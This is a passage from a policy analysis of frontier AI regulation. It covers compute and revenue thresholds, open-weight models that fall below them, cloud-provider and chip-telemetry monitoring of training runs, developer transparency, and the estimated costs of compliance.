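Z.ai is probably the clearest example. It reported that GLM-5, the February 2026 model that began its current series, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which is 7 percent of the American threshold and below even the European one. GLM-5.3 has had more training since, but its total would have to be nearly fifteen times GLM-5's to qualify as a frontier model. When Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong, it reported 2024 revenue of about $43 million, less than a tenth of California's $500 million threshold. It is also based in China, where an American state would have trouble collecting a fine.

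Alibaba earns far more than the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, but its open-weight Qwen3 models are far below the compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is also far below it, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may be considerably larger.

Some American models fall below the threshold too. Raschka's model gallery lists Amazon's Ergo with 55 billion active parameters. To reach 10^26 operations by ordinary training, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens, ten times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. A very large amount of reinforcement learning could close that gap, but that seems unlikely. So Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, probably doesn't have to publish a transparency report in California for Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company.

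Federal policy does little to fill the gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework has not covered open models so far, and Mozilla says Washington debated banning open weights in the summer and decided against it.

### Compute, revenue, spending or tested ability

The next table applies four size tests to models that someone might reasonably worry about. The spending test is the FRONTIER Act's.

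| Model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations | Developer earns over $500 million a year | Developer has spent $1 billion on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models below the US threshold | No | Probably, in most cases | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Ergo | Probably not | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | Probably not | Yes | Yes, counting SpaceX | Yes, counting SpaceX |
| GLM-5.3 | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
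| A start-up's specialised biology model | No | No | No | No |

US laws currently rely on the test that catches the fewest cases in the table. The revenue and spending tests do better in the first three rows, but only because those developers are rich for other reasons. A revenue test alone would also cover thousands of banks and retailers.

A spending test for individual models, like the one in Michigan's bill, might do better. At the chip prices assumed earlier, GLM-5 cost about $9.5 million to train, above the bill's $5 million threshold for a single model. CSIS thinks the threshold was set with DeepSeek-R1 in mind, which supposedly cost only $6 million. But dollar figures are easy to dispute. The price of computing falls every year, and a company that owns its chips can choose how to spread their cost over several models.

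None of the four tests catches the biology model, the case that led Newsom to veto S.B. 1047. Epoch searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Only a test of what the model can do, or a separate low threshold for models trained on biological data like the one in Biden's order, would cover it.

Testing a model's abilities directly is the best measure of danger but the hardest to use as a legal trigger, because a company can't know the result before training. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and how much computing power they allow. A possible compromise is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on it in November. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan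 (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. It seems a poor fit for deciding who must obey a law, because it doesn't reflect the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer most of these objections well. They can say that a threshold is meant to pick out the few companies worth a closer look, with little effort and before training ends, rather than to measure danger. A threshold can be useful for this even if it misses a lot, because compute remains a major ingredient of ability, as McCandlish himself stresses, and the largest developers have the newest abilities first. Bogaart and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United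 States, where the laws apply.

A first filter needs a second one after it. When doctors screen for a disease with a cheap test, they choose one that rarely misses a case and accept false alarms because a better test follows. S.B. 53's threshold, by contrast, misses many capable models, and no later test catches them.

The EU's system is closer to proper screening, because its threshold is lower and the European AI Office can designate a smaller model that poses systemic risk. California legislators considered a much weaker measure but dropped it. According to CSIS, the proposed clause would have had the attorney general report to the Legislature if less wealthy developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have required a new law.

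Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. McCandlish says this threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic's training is unusually efficient. This makes the proposal look somewhat less self-serving.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. In October he wrote that the bill Anthropic was circulating would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his later argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations and that the cost would fall on smaller developers. Anthropic's disclosure four days after that argument suggests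 that most of its 2026 models used far less than 10^27. "Most of Silicon Valley" is also far more than the dozen developers on Epoch's 2025 list, several of them foreign. But "eventually" is fair, because a run of 10^25 operations now costs about $14 million and will cost less each year.

His objection is strongest against heavy duties. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run can write a short report and tell the state about serious incidents, but it might struggle with outside evaluators and a yearly audit. So the threshold for basic duties should probably drop to 10^25, with heavier duties reserved for developers that are large or whose models do badly in tests. An agency would also need the power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as in Europe.

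Open-weight models are easier to test than closed ones. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 because anyone can download it, whereas testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation. The models most likely to be missed by compute thresholds are therefore among the easiest for a government to check. The government could do little to make Z.ai act on the results, but it could tell browser makers and hospitals what they will soon have to defend against.

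## What each company can see and control, and what compliance costs

A law can only make a company report what it knows or can find out. Cloud providers know a lot about how much computing their customers do but very little about the resulting models. Companies that fine-tune a model often start without the original developer's safety results. Developers can't watch how people use a model once its parameters are public. There is less evidence on compliance costs, and most of it covers the cost of paperwork rather than the safety work the paperwork describes.

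### What a cloud provider knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers could contribute to AI regulation, drawing on six interviews with providers and on published privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
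| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Providers can therefore measure computing more reliably than they can establish who is buying it. A provider would notice a customer renting 50,000 chips, but the customer might rent them through a company with an unfamiliar name. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using commercial software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners in high-risk chip sales, and rates such checks as moderately effective. Cloud providers could use the same software, but it may rely on incomplete data,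 and a check before the sale can't show what the customer does later.

The count of operations also has a margin of error. Training the 300-billion-parameter model took 75 million chip-hours. H100 chips running at their theoretical maximum would perform 2.7 × 10^26 operations in that time, but real training runs achieve only part of the maximum. The total is 1.07 × 10^26 at 40 percent of the maximum, just over the usual threshold, but falls just under it, to 9.1 × 10^25, at the 34 percent that Heim and colleagues assume for a large run. A provider can tell from its bills when a customer is far above or far below the threshold, but in a close case it needs readings from the chips or the customer's own figures.

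The last row of the table shows the more serious gap. A provider that can't see the training data can't tell a model trained on genetic sequences from one trained on novels, so it could not have applied the lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. It also can't test what the finished model can do. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not check such details without looking at customers' code or data, which they rightly considered unacceptable. Confidential computing might eventually help by letting a customer prove one fact, such as having run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else, but it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

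### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours alone don't show whether chips are training a model or running one, but their power use provides evidence. Training also works backward through the model, so it uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text and produces a different pattern of power use.

Heim and colleagues cited a 2022 result in which a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, identified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted it would work as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field had mostly run the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of machine. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

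Newer research answers some of these doubts. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports on 1,404 runs of 162 workloads across nine Nvidia chip models. Some runs trained AI models, some used them, and the rest were unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers recorded nine standard readings from each chip every second, including power use, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. On undisguised work, it did almost as well or better when tested on a type of chip absent from its training data.

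The classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. Because most customers aren't training frontier models, even that error rate could make most flags wrong. If a provider checked 1,000 large customers and ten were training, the classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three-quarters of the flagged customers would be innocent. That share could be much lower in practice, because the error rates apply to 30 seconds of readings and a provider could watch a customer for weeks. Watching longer would not help with a harmless program that looks like training every time.

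The test machines had at most eight chips each, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari found that training was harder to hide on several chips than on one. This suggests that the method might work at larger scales, but their experiments don't establish that.

The readings also have to be genuine. When a start-up rents chips from Amazon, Amazon controls the machines and can take the readings itself. But when Google trains a model on its own chips, a regulator would have to trust Google's readings or install equipment that Google couldn't tamper with.

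In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a chip's power use reveals what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The chip's owner can't alter these readings with software. But the experiment used a single chip, and a regulator would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

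Inspectors would also have to make sure they were measuring the right machines. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly put out dummy servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to replace real ones that had gone illegally to China.

Both classifiers are less reliable when somebody disguises training as other work. Both studies also counted fine-tuning as training, so the hotel-booking company that spends $250 fine-tuning a model on its refund policy could be flagged just like a company building a new frontier model. A positive result is useful only if the provider also knows how much computing the customer used.

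*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training a model and running it may become a less reliable basis for rules as the two grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction because the model has to produce many attempts at a task before the developer can reward the better ones, and a chip that only produces attempts is running the model, not training it. S.B. 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a classifier that looks for training might miss some of the computing the law counts.

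Heim and colleagues proposed asking large customers to declare what they are doing and then comparing the declaration with the readings. The 2026 results make this more practical. If a customer says it is only running a chatbot and the readings look like months of training, the provider has good reason to ask questions. The law could then penalise the customer for a false declaration instead of the provider for a wrong guess. Avellar and Grunewald suggest also comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, since very heavy computing at a biology laboratory might deserve a closer look. They rate this check as weak because a front company can choose a business that fits.

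### Work spread across several providers

Monitoring by cloud providers does little good if each provider sees only part of a training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods need less communication between sites, which makes it more feasible to divide a run among several providers. The paper says it is uncertain how many developers would try this, but that detection would probably be difficult unless the providers share information.

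Avellar and Grunewald propose a system like the ones banks use to share signs of fraud. Auditors could add up each customer's computing use from bills and records of which machines the customer used. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective but fairly intrusive, and suggest limiting them to customers above some level of use.

Sending the totals to a regulator instead would keep competing providers from seeing who is buying how much. The regulator would still have to recognise when accounts under different names belong to the same company, so good identity checks would matter as much as accurate totals.

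### What developers tell the companies that build on their models

A company that modifies a model needs to know what the original developer's tests found and, if the law counts the compute that went into the original model, how much was used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models as of May 2025. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though many of the questions were also stricter.

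Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final training run. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of the models' risks at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while bad risk results could help someone sue its developer.

Five of the 13 models had open weights, so any company could download and modify them.

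| Open-weight model | Training compute disclosed? | Amount of training data disclosed? | Risk tests published at release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | Yes | No |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | Yes | No |

Most of the missing compute figures can be roughly estimated. Anyone who downloads a model can find its parameter count, and the usual formula combines that with the amount of training data to give a rough total. This works for four of the five companies, though the total may leave out reinforcement learning. The fifth, AI21 Labs, published a figure of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but none in 2025.

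The missing risk tests matter more, because no formula can replace them. When Qwen 3, R1 and Llama 4 were released, companies building on them had no published results showing whether the original models gave dangerous help with, say, a pathogen. A company that retrains a model heavily has to test the new version anyway, but with the original model's results, it would know where to look and could tell whether its changes had made anything worse. A small firm that fine-tunes lightly probably can't run such tests.

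These five models came out before S.B. 53 took effect and were probably too small for it to cover. For models above the threshold, the risk summaries that the act requires from large developers should help companies that build on those models. However, the items that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists for the transparency report don't include training compute. California could add it with almost no extra work for developers, because they have to estimate the figure anyway to know whether the act applies. The state could let developers that consider the figure a trade secret give a range.

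### What developers can detect among their customers

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers receives the requests people send to the model. A single request may look harmless, but the developer can compare thousands from the same account. This partly answers the argument that developers can't tell a bank's email from a fraudster's.

For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the targets it could identify. A business customer or cloud provider that saw only chip-hours could not have done this. But a few of the break-ins had already succeeded, and reports like this cover only misuse that developers catch. Developers can also be slow to notice trouble on their own systems, as OpenAI was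 with the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers of closed models don't always see who uses their models either. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM and Writer said they lacked information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. Writer's model was closed, so publishing the parameters can't explain why it lacked this information. When a software firm builds a model into its own product, the developer may see only one large customer, even if the product has thousands of users.

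Developers can do none of this once someone downloads a model and runs it elsewhere. A rule requiring them to monitor misuse would therefore be reasonable for models on their own servers but impossible to follow for downloaded copies.

Companies that host open-weight models may be able to monitor how they are used. Many businesses rely on such a company to run the model for them. The company can receive their requests and suspend their accounts, much as the original developer could if it ran the model itself. The frontier laws impose no duty on a hosting company unless it is also a frontier developer. Lawmakers could require hosting companies above a certain size to watch for signs of serious misuse, though customers would want firm limits on who could read their requests. This requirement would not apply to people who run a model on their own machines.

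### What compliance costs

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called S.B. 1047's requirements "not onerous" in its June 2024 analysis of the bill. It argued that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million in computing power, and that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The first point is a good reason to expect compliance to cost little relative to the model itself. The second is a weaker reason to expect low costs, because a developer that only claims to test its models would have to start testing them.

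The Commerce Department estimated that its September 2024 reporting proposal would take all the new respondents together about 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, the most Commerce expected, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's time. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $50,000 a year per company. The estimate covers only the quarterly reports, not the cost of running the safety tests and protecting the model parameters that the reports would describe.

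The transparency index gives a rough idea of how much work disclosure takes. Seven companies each agreed to write a report covering all 100 questions, and the researchers gave them four weeks, with up to two more on request. S.B. 53 requires small developers to publish only seven basic items, which a company that knows its own product could probably write up in a few days. However, 16 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not submit a report, and one said its team was too busy.

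S.B. 53's redaction rules also add smaller costs, including legal review of each document a developer publishes. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years.

The full set of duties costs much more than a short report. If writing a safety framework, running the tests and dealing with outside auditors takes five people at $300,000 each, the cost would be $1.5 million a year. That would be 0.3 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. For a start-up that has spent $14 million on a training run of 10^25 operations, it would be more than a tenth of the cost of that run.

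The final training run is only part of a model's cost. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its small Granite models cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Most of the rest went on preparing data and running experiments. Writer reported spending about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development. If the start-up's costs divided similarly, its model would have cost about $17 million to $70 million in total, and the $1.5 million compliance cost would be 2 to 9 percent of that. Most companies that can raise such sums could afford this, but it is high enough to justify lighter duties for the smallest ones.

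None of these figures includes the cost of waiting for a regulator, which could easily be the largest cost of a law that requires approval before release. If a model would earn $1 billion in its first year, a one-month wait postpones about $83 million of revenue, more than fifty times the cost of the five-person team. Some of those sales would come later, but others would go to a competitor.

Cloud providers would pay little to collect data, because they already have most of it. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used don't measurably slow a customer's work. An earlier monitoring method, which relied on much more detailed readings, made the same work take at least 13 times as long. The larger expense would be staff to investigate hidden owners and false alarms. If each of the 30 false alarms in the earlier example took 20 hours to resolve, the total would be 600 hours, which is small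 for Amazon but noticeable for a provider with a few dozen employees.

Governments also need money to use the information. Avellar and Grunewald report that the administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal year 2027, and argue that even this would not fully close the gap between the bureau's resources and its workload. The request covers every kind of export control, so we can't use it to estimate what a frontier AI office would cost. But the shortfall they describe suggests that a rule producing thousands of reports could overwhelm the staff who have to read them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend relying more on accredited private auditors, which would shift some of the expense from taxpayers to the companies.

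The total cost of a rule also depends on how many companies it binds.

| Who would have duties | Number of companies | Who made the estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of models at or above 10^26 operations | 2 in May 2026 | CSIS, from Epoch AI's data | Models whose compute outsiders can't estimate |
| Developers of models above 10^25 operations | About 12 in mid-2025 | Epoch AI | Developers that have passed the line since |
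| Developers and cluster owners under Commerce's September 2024 proposal | At most 15 | Commerce Department | Later growth in the number of large clusters |
| Companies earning over $500 million, if fine-tuning a frontier model made them developers | Up to about 9,100 | *More on SB 53* | Smaller companies, and how many of the 9,100 would fine-tune one |

Meeting the full duties would cost 15 developers $1.5 million a year each, or about $22 million in total. Requiring reports from all 9,100 companies in the last row, at $50,000 a year per company, would cost $455 million, about twenty times as much, and most of the reports would describe customer-service bots.
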